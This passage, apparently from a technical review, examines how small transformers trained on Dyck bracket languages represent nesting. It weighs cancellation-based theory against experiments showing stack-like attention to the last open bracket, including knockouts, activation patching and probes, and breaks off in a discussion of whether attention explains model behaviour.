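The more cautious version fits the evidence better. The experiment sections do not give the share of stack-like runs or a cut-off for counting a run as stack-like. The support for "most" comes from the attention maps Wen and colleagues chose to show. The maps for seeds 0 to 3 look less like a selection because the seeds are consecutive, but they show only the third layer.

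Attention variation cannot fill this gap, because it compares models with each other and not with a stack. Two perfectly stack-like models have a variation of zero, so the average variation does limit how many such models there can be. But the main figure of 2.20 sets a very loose limit. Two models can differ by as much as 28 on a string of 15 tokens, so even if 38 of the 40 models were perfectly stack-like, the other two could differ from them enough to produce an average of 2.20. The average does not rule this out, although the maps make it unlikely.

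The same reasoning is more useful for the third layer. Let p be the share of runs that are perfectly stack-like there. Both models in a pair belong to this group with probability of about p², and those pairs have no variation. All other pairs have at most 36. For Dyck(2, 4), this gives

$$36\,(1-p^2)\ge 24.06,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\le 0.58$$

At most about 60% of the runs could therefore have a perfectly stack-like third layer. The limit is about 89% for the second layer of the two-layer models, where a lookup of the last open bracket is more likely to happen. The actual shares may be lower, and many models could come close to the pattern without matching it perfectly.

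The case is strongest for models with a minimal first layer and the combined encoding. If half of the training runs for these models produced perfectly stack-like attention and the other half produced uniform attention, the average variation on a 15-token string would be about 6, but Wen and colleagues measured 0.24. So nearly all the runs must have similar attention on the test string, and a few attention maps can represent the rest fairly well, at least for runs with the same learning rate. But the result is also least surprising for these models, because their minimal first layer prevents them from being stack-like on every string.

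Wen and colleagues and Ebrahimi and colleagues could also disagree about the same model, because they use different standards. Ebrahimi and colleagues required only that one of four heads give its highest weight to the last open bracket. Wen and colleagues looked at the whole attention map of a single head and asked whether it resembled a stack. If a closing bracket gives 30% of its attention to the last open bracket and 14% to each of five other tokens, that row passes the test of Ebrahimi and colleagues but might not look stack-like on a map.

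Looking at the whole attention map can also make a model seem more stack-like than it is. In a perfectly stack-like pattern, every opening bracket attends to itself, so a model in which every token attends to itself would match the pattern in at least half of its rows, even though no closing bracket attends to the last open one. The informative rows are those of closing brackets that leave another bracket open. A direct measure would be the average weight on the last open bracket across these rows, calculated separately for each of the 40 seeds. The distribution of these averages would show how many runs are stack-like under any cut-off.

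The task may matter as much as the measure. With two bracket types, the model only has to choose between two possibilities, and in strings shorter than 28 tokens, even uniform attention gives the last open bracket at least 1/28 of the weight. A network can plausibly learn to amplify this signal, so there may be little pressure to attend more selectively. The additional experiments use at most three bracket types and the same length limit. In the 2026 models of Sharma and colleagues, which handle 20 or more types, second-layer attention does concentrate on the last open bracket.

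The effect of using a single head is harder to predict. A single-head model cannot use one head to track the stack and others for different computations, as the four-head models of Ebrahimi and colleagues could. However, its one head must retrieve the type needed for every closing bracket, which might make its attention more selective. Wen and colleagues' results therefore show that standard training on a small Dyck language often produces attention that does not look like a stack, but the rate may not carry over to more bracket types, longer strings or more heads.

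## Cancellation errors and accuracy on longer strings

Matched brackets must cancel exactly only if a model predicts optimally at every length, and trained models never quite do. Theorem 2 of Wen and colleagues limits how much residue matched brackets can leave in a nearly optimal model, and their experiments test whether models with less residue are more accurate on long strings.

### Residue and signal

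The theorem compares two quantities at a closing bracket q that leaves at least one bracket still open. The first is a vector S, the residue that one matched pair leaves in the attention output at q before softmax divides by the total weight.

The second quantity, P, measures the signal, meaning the attention output when the prefix contains almost no matched brackets. Each prefix consists of some open brackets, called the stack, followed by a single matched pair that ends in q. If q is ")" at depth 1, the possible prefixes are "(()" and "[()". For each prefix, Wen and colleagues add up the contributions of all its tokens, including the start token, and take the length of the resulting vector. They find the stack with the shortest vector, and P is the shortest length among stacks with a different bracket on top. In the example, which has only two candidates, P is the longer of the two lengths.

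The length of the residue means nothing by itself, because doubling W_V doubles it without changing the model's predictions. But doubling W_V also doubles P, so the ratio stays the same. The balance violation is the average of this ratio over all kinds of matched pair and closing bracket:

$$\beta=\mathbb E\left[\frac{\lVert\mathbf S_{\text{pair},\,q}\rVert}{P_q}\right]$$

### The bound for nearly optimal models

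Theorem 2 assumes a minimal first layer and a second feed-forward network that magnifies distances by at most a factor γ. If the model's loss on strings of length N is close enough to the optimum, then every matched pair and every closing bracket q satisfy

$$\lVert\mathbf S_{\text{pair},\,q}\rVert\le\frac{C}{N}\,P_q$$

where C does not depend on N. A string of N tokens has at most N/2 matched pairs, so their combined residue is at most C/2 times the signal, however long the string is.

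The proof is a finite version of the pumping argument. It uses two prefixes of about N tokens that begin with the same long stretch of closed brackets and end in the same token, but have different types of bracket on top of the stack. To predict nearly optimally after both, the model must keep the two inputs to its feed-forward network at least a minimum distance apart that depends on γ.

The closed stretch adds the same vector to both sums. If that vector were more than R times as long as P, for some constant R, rescaling would bring the two inputs too close together. The closed stretch consists mostly of roughly N/2 copies of one pair, so each copy can contribute only a small share of the permitted total. Wen and colleagues derive C = 16DR. The factor D appears because a deeper pair must sit inside other pairs, and the proof must separate its residue from theirs.

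### Whether the theorem applies to the trained models

The theorem requires N to be greater than 8D and the loss to be at most

$$\left(\frac{q(1-q)}{k^2}\right)^{N}\varepsilon$$

for a small constant ε, where q is now the probability of an opening bracket. In the main experiments, k is 2, D is 4 and q is 0.5. The shortest length the theorem covers is therefore 33 tokens, longer than any training string. At that length, the factor in front of ε is (1/16)³³, or about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁰.

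This must refer to the loss above the unavoidable minimum, because even predicting the correct probabilities after "[()", which are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, gives an expected squared error of 0.625.

The factor is so small because the proof starts from an average over all prefixes but must give a guarantee for two particular ones, which may be very rare. Wen and colleagues use the factor as a loose lower limit on the probability of any prefix. With these settings, the rarest prefix of 33 tokens has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁵, so a more careful proof could allow a much larger loss. But sampling test strings could not confirm even that weaker requirement, since it would take around 10¹⁵ strings to see the rarest prefix once.

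The bound is also weak for short strings. If the model predicts perfectly and its feed-forward network doesn't magnify distances (γ = 1), the constants in the proof give a C of about 430. At 33 tokens, a single pair could then leave a residue 13 times as large as the signal without violating the bound. The bound guarantees a residue smaller than the signal only for strings of more than about 430 tokens, and a larger γ weakens it further.

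A corollary covers training with weight decay, an extra penalty on large weights. For any N, if the decay is weak enough, the weights that minimize the penalized loss satisfy a bound of the same form. The corollary replaces the tiny loss threshold with the assumption that training finds the exact minimum, which is no easier to check. The theorem is a good reason to measure balance violation, but it does not guarantee that any of the trained models has low balance violation.

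### Why short strings hide the residue

The invented example from the pumping argument shows roughly which balance violations matter. The two prefixes contribute (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and each added pair contributes (0, β), so the ratio of residue to signal is β. The table shows how far apart the two outputs are after rescaling, with ten added pairs (the most that fit into a training string) and with 220 (a prefix of about 450 tokens).

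| Residue relative to signal | Distance after 10 pairs | Distance after 220 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 1.41 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 1.99 | 0.83 |
| 0.001 | 2.00 | 1.95 |

Models with ratios of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 can all easily distinguish the two prefixes on training strings, so the training loss barely favors the smallest ratio. On the long prefixes, the models differ by a factor of more than 20. Two models trained from different seeds could therefore have nearly the same training accuracy but very different accuracy on longer strings.

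The example assumes that all residues point in the same direction, but balance violation does not depend on their direction. Suppose round pairs leave a residue r and square pairs leave −r. Among 220 pairs of random type, one type typically outnumbers the other by about 15, so the residues add up to about 15r instead of 220r. Such a model could have a high balance violation and still do well on random strings, but it would fail on a string in which all the added pairs were round.

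### Accuracy on prefixes of 400 to 500 tokens

To test the link between cancellation errors and accuracy on longer strings, Wen and colleagues used models with a minimal first layer and the combined encoding, which gives each pair of bracket type and depth its own vector entry. These models receive the correct depth at any length, so their errors on long strings must arise after the first layer. An ordinary model also has to compute the depth over hundreds of tokens, and may get it wrong.

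After standard training, balance violations were high, and models with higher violations tended to be less accurate on prefixes of 400 to 500 tokens. The theory predicts this negative correlation, but Wen and colleagues do not quantify its strength in their discussion.

A model that uses only the current token would already score about 81% on such prefixes. A model with 90% accuracy has therefore closed less than half the gap between guessing and perfect accuracy on the brackets that require information from earlier tokens.

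Wen and colleagues then tried to reduce the balance violation directly. They added a contrastive penalty to the training loss, which compares the model's predictions on a string s with its predictions on the same string after some closed brackets:

$$R(s)=\mathbb E_{r,\,p_r}\Big[\big\lVert\mathcal T(s\mid p_r\,s)-\mathcal T(s)\big\rVert^2\Big]$$

Here p_r is r nested matched pairs, with r drawn at random from 1 to D, and T is the model's outputs at the positions of s, before they become probabilities. For example, if s is "[()" and p_r is "([])", the penalty is the mean squared difference between the outputs for "[()" alone and the outputs for the last three tokens of "([])[()". Every bracket in "([])" is closed, so it should not affect what may come next.

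Models trained with this penalty had lower balance violations and were more accurate on long prefixes. The penalty adds at most eight tokens, which would extend the longest training string to only 35, so the improvement at 400 to 500 tokens can't come from training on strings that long.

Nesting the pairs also helps. With one pair in front, only the residue of a pair at depth 1 can disturb the outputs, while two nested pairs add the residue of a pair at depth 2, and so on. If neither one pair nor two nested pairs shifted the attention output, the residues at both depths would have to be zero. However, the penalty acts on the model's outputs, so it also falls if the feed-forward network becomes insensitive to the residues, even if attention cancels them no better than before.

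### Where the correlation disappears

Wen and colleagues trained the models on complete strings in the main experiment, then repeated the experiment using prefixes. The negative correlation between balance violation and long-string accuracy did not appear in the repeat, but the contrastive penalty still lowered the violation and significantly improved accuracy.

The penalty may work for a more general reason. It directly trains the model not to change its predictions because of earlier closed brackets, and a prefix of 450 tokens consists almost entirely of closed brackets. Better balance in attention could then be one of several effects of the penalty, and accuracy could improve through the others.

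Balance violation may also be too crude an average to predict accuracy. It weights each kind of pair equally, however often the pair occurs, and it counts residues that offset each other as if they added up. Measuring the actual sum of residues on each test prefix could separate these explanations. So far, the two experiments support the penalty as a way to improve accuracy on longer strings, but they give only mixed support to balance violation as a predictor of it.

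Test strings could also be chosen to make cancellation harder. *Exploration of Fast-Slow Latent Recurrence for Train-Short, Test-Long Generalization* (2026) describes a suitable design for Dyck(30, 5), in which models train on 10,000 strings of at most 40 tokens and are tested at lengths of up to 2,560. One test uses random strings. The other begins with a random number of opening brackets and then repeats the same short block of openings and closings indefinitely, as in "([" followed by "()()()". This is almost exactly the string from the pumping argument, and because the pairs are identical, their residues cannot offset each other. If a model did well on the random strings and badly on the repeated ones, that would suggest its residues offset each other only on average.

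Longer strings can also be deeper than the training strings. Sharma and colleagues test length and depth separately for Dyck(20, 10). For length, they train on strings of at most 64 tokens and test on strings of at least 128. For depth, they train on strings that never go deeper than 4 and test on strings that reach at least 8. Length and depth are less likely to be confused in Dyck(2, 4), where even a short string can reach every depth.

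### Normalization and the spread between runs

Residues are one reason for errors on long strings. Another is that the open bracket's contribution shrinks as the string grows, unless the model normalizes the attention output. Zsámboki and colleagues found that such normalization helped on Dyck(8, 10), and it also helped on other bounded Dyck languages. On those other languages, models did best when they normalized both the input and the output of each attention and feed-forward block, and worst when they normalized only the input.

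The results vary considerably across the 100 models, but this variation doesn't isolate the effect of the random seed, because each model also has its own randomly drawn training settings. The peak learning rate can differ by a factor of up to 1,000 between models, and the weight decay by a factor of up to a million. Two models with different accuracy on long strings may therefore differ because of the learning rate, the starting weights or both. The varied settings do make the comparison of normalization schemes more convincing, because the advantage doesn't depend on one lucky choice of settings.

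Zsámboki and colleagues also use a different measure from Wen and colleagues. They use the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and correct probabilities. In their data, when both opening and closing are possible, the correct closing bracket has a probability of 1/2 and each of the eight opening brackets has 1/16. A model that spreads the closing probability evenly over all eight types has a distance of about 0.44. A model that gives the correct closing bracket 0.6 instead of 0.5, and takes the difference evenly from the opening brackets, has a distance of 0.1 although it makes no matching errors. The distance can therefore increase on long strings even if the model has not lost track of the open bracket.

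Zsámboki and colleagues saw larger distances in languages with a smaller depth limit. They suspect this is because the models misjudge how likely the string is to end. The end-of-string token is legal whenever no bracket is open, which happens more often in these languages.

*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* reports a more general failure on Dyck languages with a depth limit and one or two bracket types. Its models learned these languages at the input sizes seen in training, as every applicable theory predicts, but they failed to generalize from training sizes of 8 to 32 to test sizes up to 256. The experiment covered three model sizes, nine position encodings and five seeds, and one successful model would have been enough to count an input size as solved.

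The standard was strict, because the model had to get the whole answer right at least 90% of the time. If a model predicts each closing bracket correctly 99.9% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all 128 brackets right only 88% of the time. It would fail this test but look nearly perfect by Wen and colleagues' measure.

With one bracket type, there is no type to retrieve, so the model's failure cannot come from losing the type among the residues of matched pairs. The model must have failed in some other way, perhaps by losing track of depth. With one type and no depth limit, at least one of the models did generalize to longer strings. Cancellation is therefore unlikely to explain every failure on long Dyck strings, though it may explain some.

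Runs can also differ a lot on strings of familiar length. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) reports five runs of a six-layer model designed so that its trained weights can be translated into a readable program. Whole-string accuracy ranged from 90.2% to 97.6% with one bracket type and from 81.9% to 96.5% with two. With this much variation between runs, comparing one balanced and one unbalanced model on long strings would prove very little.

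### Different algorithms or different approximations?

Wen and colleagues conclude from the poor accuracy on long prefixes that their models "do not correctly identify the parsing algorithm". This raises an objection to their broader argument. The attention patterns may differ between seeds because each model makes different errors. A model can make many kinds of error and still do well on short strings, so one seed might leave large residues while another mixes up a few rare stacks. The variety would then show that there are many ways to approximate the answer, and a model that had to handle every length might learn to attend to the last open bracket whatever the seed.

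A transformer does not have to imitate a stack to solve the task perfectly. According to the theory, a model can be optimal at every length with any second-layer scores that satisfy the balance condition. Uniform attention in both layers is one example. The network that Yang and colleagues describe, which removes matched pairs one round at a time, is also exact, though it judges complete strings and doesn't predict the next token.

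Trained models with stack-like attention can also make errors on long strings. Ebrahimi and colleagues' models with a start token were compatible with a stack on most longer strings, but they failed on more than a quarter of the longest ones tested. If failing on long strings makes a model only an approximation, these stack-like models are approximations too.

The objection still applies to the trained models. Exact solutions without a stack have been proven to exist, but that doesn't show that any of the training runs learned one, and the results on longer strings suggest that standard training usually didn't produce one.

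*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) proves that if two transformers with fixed numerical precision agree exactly on all strings up to a certain length, they agree on all longer strings too. So if one seed succeeds on a string of 450 tokens and another fails, they must also disagree on some string within that length. The two seeds can still have similar accuracy in training, because 97% accuracy does not imply exact agreement and the critical length may be far greater than 27 tokens. The result covers only outputs, so two models could agree on every string and still attend to different brackets.

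One could test this directly by selecting the seeds that remain accurate at 400 to 500 tokens and measuring how much attention varies among them alone. If their attention patterns were nearly identical, most of the variety in the full set would probably come from faulty approximations. Wide variation would make the approximation objection much weaker. The models trained with the contrastive penalty would be good candidates, but Wen and colleagues do not report how much attention varies among them.

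## Trained models that do attend to the last open bracket

Most of the attention maps that Wen and colleagues show do not look like a stack. Sharma and colleagues used the same small design, two layers with one attention head each, but trained it on much larger bracket languages. In nearly all their runs, about 98% or more of the second-layer attention from closing brackets goes to the last open bracket. Blocking this connection reduced accuracy on distant pairs from almost 100% to chance.

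The base models learn Dyck(20, 10) and have a width of 16, 32 or 64. Four harder variants, all of width 64, learn Dyck(20, 18), Dyck(30, 14), Dyck(40, 10) and Dyck(40, 18). In the base models of width 64, the last open bracket gets an attention weight of 0.98 to 0.997, compared with about 0.013 under uniform attention. By step 5,000 of 500,000, the second layer already concentrates on the last open bracket, and accuracy is close to its ceiling.

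It is unclear how often the training data generator closes a bracket. At intermediate depths, it samples "uniformly from k opening brackets or the one correct closing bracket". With 20 types, this could mean that the next bracket is a closing one with probability 1/21, or that opening and closing are equally likely and only the type of an opening bracket is uniform. The final losses of the harder variants, 2.145 to 2.482, fit the second reading better. A perfect model's loss would be roughly 2.15 to 2.50 under that reading, but only about 1.6 to 1.9 under the first. The opening probability was therefore probably 0.5, as in the main experiments of Wen and colleagues.

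### Which position does the attending

Sharma and colleagues write that a closing bracket attends to the "matching opener", which could mean two things. In "[(())]", the model predicts the final "]" when it reads the fifth token. The "matching opener" could be the second token, which the fifth token closes, or the first token, which is the last open bracket at that point.

Only the second meaning fits the results. A model that put 98% of its second-layer attention on a bracket that had just closed could hardly predict the next one, and blocking that connection would not ruin the prediction. For distant pairs, the model also always makes the prediction at a closing bracket, because the string between the two partners is a complete bracket string and must end in one. The pattern is therefore the stack-like attention that Ebrahimi and colleagues looked for, at least at closing brackets.

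### Blocking one connection

A knockout blocks an attention connection without changing the model's parameters. Sharma and colleagues set the attention score for the last open bracket to minus infinity before softmax, so its attention weight becomes zero and the other attention weights grow so that they still sum to one. They then measure accuracy on matching brackets at least ten positions apart. Matching brackets always have an even number of tokens between them, so brackets this far apart enclose at least five complete pairs.

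The table gives results for the harder variants. Accuracy after the knockout is the original accuracy minus the drop that Sharma and colleagues report.

| Language | Weight on last open bracket | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Guessing among k types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck(20, 18) | 0.986 | 99.99% | 4.6% | 5.0% |
| Dyck(30, 14) | 0.983 | 99.81% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Dyck(40, 10) | 0.990 | 99.93% | 2.2% | 2.5% |
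| Dyck(40, 18) | 0.983 | 99.86% | 2.7% | 2.5% |

Accuracy drops by 0.967 on average, to about the level of random guessing. The models seem to have no other way to determine the bracket type.

Blocking a random connection instead lowers accuracy by only 0.014. This is a weak comparison, because the other connections each carry only about 0.0002 of the attention, so removing one changes almost nothing. The 0.014 drop may come from trials that happened to block the connection to the last open bracket. If the random choice can include that connection, it will be picked about 1.4% of the time, which alone would lower accuracy by about 0.014.

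The knockout also increases attention to the other brackets. Removing a weight of 0.985 makes all the other weights grow by a factor of about 67, so the model reads from brackets it would normally ignore. Their types could mask a weaker signal from elsewhere in the model. A less disruptive test would change the type of the last open bracket and leave the attention connections in place.

### Where the bracket type arrives

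Activation patching, a test of this kind, compares two inputs that differ in one respect, such as "[(())" and "((())", which need different closing brackets. Sharma and colleagues make these pairs by changing the type of one opening bracket, and keep those where the change makes the model predict a closing bracket that would be wrong for the original string.

They first run the model on the original string and save its internal vectors at five points: after the embedding and after each layer's attention and feed-forward network. They then run it on the changed string, replacing one vector with its saved counterpart. If the original prediction returns, the saved vector contained the information the model needed to make it.

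Replacing the vector at the predicting position has no effect before the second layer's attention, but completely restores the original prediction immediately after it.

The choice of strings and the model's architecture guarantee some of these results. The two strings differ only in an earlier bracket, so the predicting position has the same vector after the embedding in both runs, and replacing it changes nothing. After the second layer's attention, no more information moves between positions, so the saved vector determines the prediction, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge.

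The measurements after the first layer's attention and after its feed-forward network are informative because first-layer attention is spread broadly and could already have brought some trace of the bracket type to the predicting position. Restoring that trace does not bring back the original prediction, so the model must get the type in the second layer. The knockout shows which earlier token supplied the type, which patching this position cannot do. Together, the two experiments are strong evidence that the second layer gets the type from the last open bracket.

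### Reading depth and distance from the vectors

The second layer has to identify the last open bracket in order to attend to it. The hand-built network of Yao and colleagues does this by comparing depths, which raises the question of whether trained models also represent depth.

A linear probe is a formula, fitted after training, that estimates a quantity from a model's internal vectors. The depth probe multiplies each entry of a position's vector by a fitted number and adds up the results. If its estimates are accurate, depth is decodable from the vectors, but the model may not use it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), a study of image transformers that count, makes the same distinction between information that a probe can recover and information that changes the output when altered.

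Sharma and colleagues take their vectors from the residual stream, the vector that each position carries through the network and every layer updates. They also fit a probe for distance in the parse tree, the diagram of how the brackets nest. In "([{}])", the round brackets are five positions apart in the string but two steps apart in the tree. The probe projects each vector to 32 numbers, and the distance between two projections should match the distance in the tree.

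| Probe | Measure | Familiar strings | Longer strings | Deeper strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | Correlation | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Depth | R² | 0.44 | −2.20 | −1.00 |
| Distance | Correlation | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Distance | R² | −0.17 | −1.98 | −1.18 |

The correlation shows whether the estimates rise and fall with the true values. R² compares the probe's squared error with the error from always guessing the average. It is 1 for a perfect probe, 0 for one that only matches that guess, and negative for one that does worse.

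In Sharma and colleagues' base model, the probe for distance does worse than always predicting the average, even on familiar strings, so distance does not fit their description of all their signals as "strongly decodable". The description fits depth better, especially in the harder variants, where R² is between 0.71 and 0.89. It fits the type of the last open bracket best, since a separate probe recovers the type with 100% accuracy on familiar, longer and deeper strings.

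### Removing what the probes found

Sharma and colleagues then test whether the models use depth and distance by removing the directions that the probes rely on. If the columns of U are perpendicular directions of length one, the removal changes a vector h to

$$h'=h-UU^\top h$$

For example, removing the direction (1, 0) from (3, 4) leaves (0, 4). Removing directions erases information that lies only in them and leaves everything perpendicular to them unchanged.

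Removing the depth direction does not lower long-distance accuracy at all in the harder variants. The results for distance in the base model depend on the number of directions:

| Directions removed | Accuracy drop, distance probe | Accuracy drop, random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.000 | 0.197 |
| 4 | 0.006 | 0.301 |
| 8 | 0.015 | 0.485 |
| 16 | 0.316 | 0.625 |
| 32 | 0.458 | 0.751 |

Removing up to eight directions barely reduces accuracy, although removing the same number of random directions reduces it a lot. The averages for 16 and 32 directions combine very different outcomes. For 16, the standard deviation is 0.447, close to the largest value possible with this average, so accuracy must have dropped almost completely in about a third of the measurements and hardly at all in the others.

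One possible explanation is that these averages combine models of different widths. Removing 16 directions from a model of width 16 deletes the whole vector, and removing 32 does the same at width 32. If one of three models failed at 16 directions and one of two at 32, the averages and standard deviations would look like the reported ones. This is only a guess, because Sharma and colleagues label these results as width 64.

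Sharma and colleagues conclude that the models' predictions do not depend on the depth and distance information in the residual stream. But long-distance accuracy measures only whether the model chooses the right type of closing bracket. A model could use depth to decide whether another bracket may open, and this measure would not detect it.

The probes read vectors from the end of the second layer. If the removal also happens there, it comes after the model has attended to the last open bracket, so it cannot show whether the model used depth to find that bracket.

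A third removal experiment raises doubts about the method. When Sharma and colleagues removed the direction that their probe uses for the type of the last open bracket, accuracy fell much less than with the knockout. They take this as a sign that the models use the type through attention and not through the residual stream. But the final prediction depends only on the residual stream at the predicting position, so the type must be there, and the removal must have left enough information about it for the model to use. Removing the directions for depth and distance could also have left enough information about them for the model to use.

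### Removing the same directions from queries and keys

An experiment in the appendix comes closer to testing whether the lookup uses this information. Sharma and colleagues map the probe's directions into the second layer's queries and keys, remove those components, and recalculate the attention weights. The weight on the last open bracket falls by 0.778 with 8 directions, 0.816 with 16 and 0.890 with 32. A weight that starts at 0.98 would drop to about 0.2 or less.

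Removing the components from only the queries or only the keys also does serious damage. Keeping only these components is harmful too, so the lookup depends on more than the probe's directions.

This qualifies the paper's main claim that only the last open bracket is "causally used". The models may well use depth or distance to find that bracket, even if they no longer need either afterwards. Sharma and colleagues themselves write that attention likely uses the geometry that the probes detect.

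However, they report no comparison with random directions for this experiment. Removing random directions from the residual stream was very damaging, so removing them from the queries and keys might be too. The experiment shows that the lookup needs something in these directions, but not that this something is depth or distance.

*Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* reports a much clearer effect from removing a single direction that encodes stack depth, with accuracy on sequences falling to nearly 0%. Its models learn counter languages, in which a count determines what may come next. The results need not conflict, because removing depth from these models removes that count, whereas in Dyck(20, 10) it leaves the type of the last open bracket in place.

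### Longer strings for the probes, not the models

Sharma and colleagues report long-distance accuracy of at least 99.4% on strings longer or deeper than those in a matching training set. The sizes of these sets suggest that only the probes were trained on the shorter or shallower strings, so the result may not show length generalization, which the 2023 models mostly lacked.

The length test uses 759 strings for training and 124 for testing, and the depth test uses 567 and 288. Both fit within the set of 1,000 strings on which Sharma and colleagues trained their probes. The base models had already been trained on 10,000 strings of 22 to 512 tokens. The results therefore show that the lookup works at lengths up to about 500 when training covers such lengths, but neither test includes strings several times longer than those the base models were trained on.

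### Two runs that worked differently

Sharma and colleagues repeated their base experiment at width 64 with three more seeds and trained models with two more seeds on Dyck(40, 18). They mention one run that reached similar accuracy with the first layer's attention specialized instead of the second's, and say this leaves open whether the solution is unique. They also count the four harder variants as evidence that the result does not depend on the seed, but their training table lists the same seed, 42, for all four.

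The unusual run is more surprising than it may seem, because a first-layer head cannot find the last open bracket on every string. It receives only each token and its position, as these two prefixes show:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Last open bracket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A prefix that needs ")" | ( | ( | [ | ] | ) | Position 1 |
| A prefix that needs "]" | ( | ( | [ | ( | ) | Position 3 |

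Positions 1, 3 and 5 contain the same tokens in both prefixes, so in the first layer position 5 gives the same scores to positions 1 and 3 in both. If position 1 scores higher, the lookup is wrong on the second prefix, and if position 3 scores higher, it is wrong on the first. A run that relies on a specialized first layer must either do something other than a perfect stack lookup in that layer or complete the lookup in the second. Using the knockout and activation patching on this run would help show which.

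The second exception comes from a simple grammar task. Sharma and colleagues trained the same architecture to match a verb to its subject in sentences built from a template. Up to three phrases containing other nouns can separate the subject from the verb. For example, a verb following "the keys to the cabinet" must agree with "keys", not "cabinet". Models trained from four seeds all reached 99.2% to 99.4% accuracy. In three of them, blocking the second layer's connection from verb to subject reduced accuracy to chance (50%).

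In the fourth, this was not enough, because some information about the subject passed through the first layer. Accuracy collapsed only when Sharma and colleagues blocked the connection in both layers. Unlike the unusual Dyck run, this run is easy to explain, because the template has a single subject and a first-layer head can find it from the words and their positions.

Someone who tested only the second layer in these two runs could wrongly conclude that the models don't depend on attention to a particular earlier token. The exceptions also show that training with different seeds can produce different solutions, even in a setup that usually leads to a stack lookup. With so few seeds, it is hard to say how often this happens.

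### Why the two sets of models may differ

Wen and colleagues and Sharma and colleagues trained two-layer, single-head models on the same kind of task, but most other details of the experiments differ:

| | Wen and colleagues (main experiments) | Sharma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Bracket types | 2 | 20 (up to 40 in harder variants) |
| Depth limit | 4 | 10 (up to 18) |
| Training strings | Fewer than 28 tokens | 22 to 512 tokens, average 147 (base models) |
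| Width | 50 | 16, 32 or 64 |
| Position encoding | Linear or none | Learned |
| LayerNorm | After the residual connection in standard models, before it in the theory | After the residual connection |
| Training | To convergence with a fixed first layer | 500,000 steps (base), 300,000 (harder variants) |
| Random starts | 40 per architecture | A few |

No experiment has changed these factors one at a time, so every explanation for the different attention patterns is untested. Long training is an unlikely explanation, since the pattern was already present after 5,000 steps. The position of LayerNorm is also unlikely to explain the difference, since it is the same in the standard models of Wen and colleagues.

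The number of bracket types could matter because it affects how much identifying the right type lowers a model's loss. A model that correctly predicts a closing bracket but guesses its type at random has an extra loss of 0.69 with two types and 3.0 with twenty. However, stack-like attention doesn't require more than two types, because Ebrahimi and colleagues found it in a model trained on two.

Longer strings may make models more likely to concentrate attention on the last open bracket. In a string of 500 tokens, uniform attention gives that bracket a weight of only 0.002, and LayerNorm does not restore this weak signal to full strength when it comes after the residual connection. Concentrated attention keeps the signal strong at any length. A learned position encoding could also help, because it gives every position its own vector, which may make it easier to pick out the most recent of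 several brackets at the same depth.

Model width is another possible explanation. Wen and colleagues' construction for making matched brackets cancel needs vectors with at least 2kD + 1 entries, while a stack lookup for 20 bracket types can work with about ten.

| Language | Entries for the cancellation construction | Width of the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Dyck(2, 4) | 17 | 50 |
| Dyck(20, 10) | 401 | 16, 32 or 64 |
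| Dyck(20, 18) | 721 | 64 |
| Dyck(40, 10) | 801 | 64 |
| Dyck(30, 14) | 841 | 64 |
| Dyck(40, 18) | 1,441 | 64 |

The main models of Wen and colleagues (2023) were wide enough for this construction, but none of the models of Sharma and colleagues (2026) were. The construction needs only 49 entries even for Dyck(3, 8), the largest language in the 2023 paper's additional experiments. Limited width may therefore have made the 2026 models more likely to learn a stack lookup.

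A narrower model could still rely on cancellation by representing different bracket types with directions that overlap slightly. These overlaps would add noise when the model reads the type of the last open bracket from a sum over the whole stack.

Suppose ten brackets are open, get equal attention, and are represented by random directions. If the signal from the last open bracket has size 1, the other nine typically add noise of roughly 0.38 at width 64 and 0.75 at width 16. With 19 wrong types to rule out, the narrower model would often make mistakes, yet even the least accurate base model gets 98.2% of distant pairs right. Trained directions can overlap less harmfully than random ones, so this calculation does not rule out a solution based on cancellation. But it suggests that a narrow model could make fewer mistakes by putting more of its attention on the last open bracket.

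Changing only the width would test this. Dyck(20, 10) models with a width of 512 would be wide enough for the cancellation construction, and Dyck(2, 4) models with a width of 12 would not. If the wide models still attended almost entirely to the last open bracket and the narrow ones did not, width would be a poor explanation for the difference.

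## What attention patterns reveal about behaviour

Claims about what a model computes, what its output depends on, and how it will behave on new inputs each need their own evidence, because an attention pattern can look meaningful without affecting the output or predict behaviour without causing it. For example, suppose an attention map for the prefix "[(())" shows the last token attending almost entirely to the "[". The map alone doesn't establish that the model is looking up the last unclosed bracket, that its prediction depends on this connection, or that it will also close brackets correctly in longer and deeper strings.

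### The dispute over attention as explanation

The best-known dispute about such claims began with *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), in which Jain and Wallace mainly studied LSTMs, an older type of network. These LSTMs read a text in both directions and then use attention to combine the vectors for its words. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, words with high attention weights should also matter by other measures, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

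Attention weights did not consistently agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing them did not always change the output. One such measure is how strongly the output responds to small changes in the word. Its average rank correlation with attention ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across datasets, where 1 is perfect agreement. In one negative film review, the model attended to "waste", but Jain and Wallace found very different weights, favouring words such as "was", that gave practically the same output.

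For a simpler network that processes each word separately before attention, the correlations were between 0.48 and 0.84. This difference makes sense because an LSTM's vector for a word also contains information about the surrounding words, so the weight on a position is not just the weight on that word. The second layer of a transformer has the same problem, since the first layer has already mixed information from different tokens.

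In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied that whether attention explains a model's behaviour depends on what counts as an explanation, and that a fair test must take the whole model into account. They proposed four tests, including comparing learned attention with uniform weights and measuring how much attention normally varies between seeds. They found that misleading alternative weights, even when they exist, do poorly on a simple diagnostic test. In their view, the earlier experiments therefore do not show that attention is useless for explanation.

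Bracket models illustrate both positions. Uniform attention and a very uneven pattern can each belong to a model that correctly predicts "]" after "[(())", but the two models need different value vectors. If we put the uneven weights from the earlier example into the uniform model and change nothing else, the matched pairs no longer cancel:

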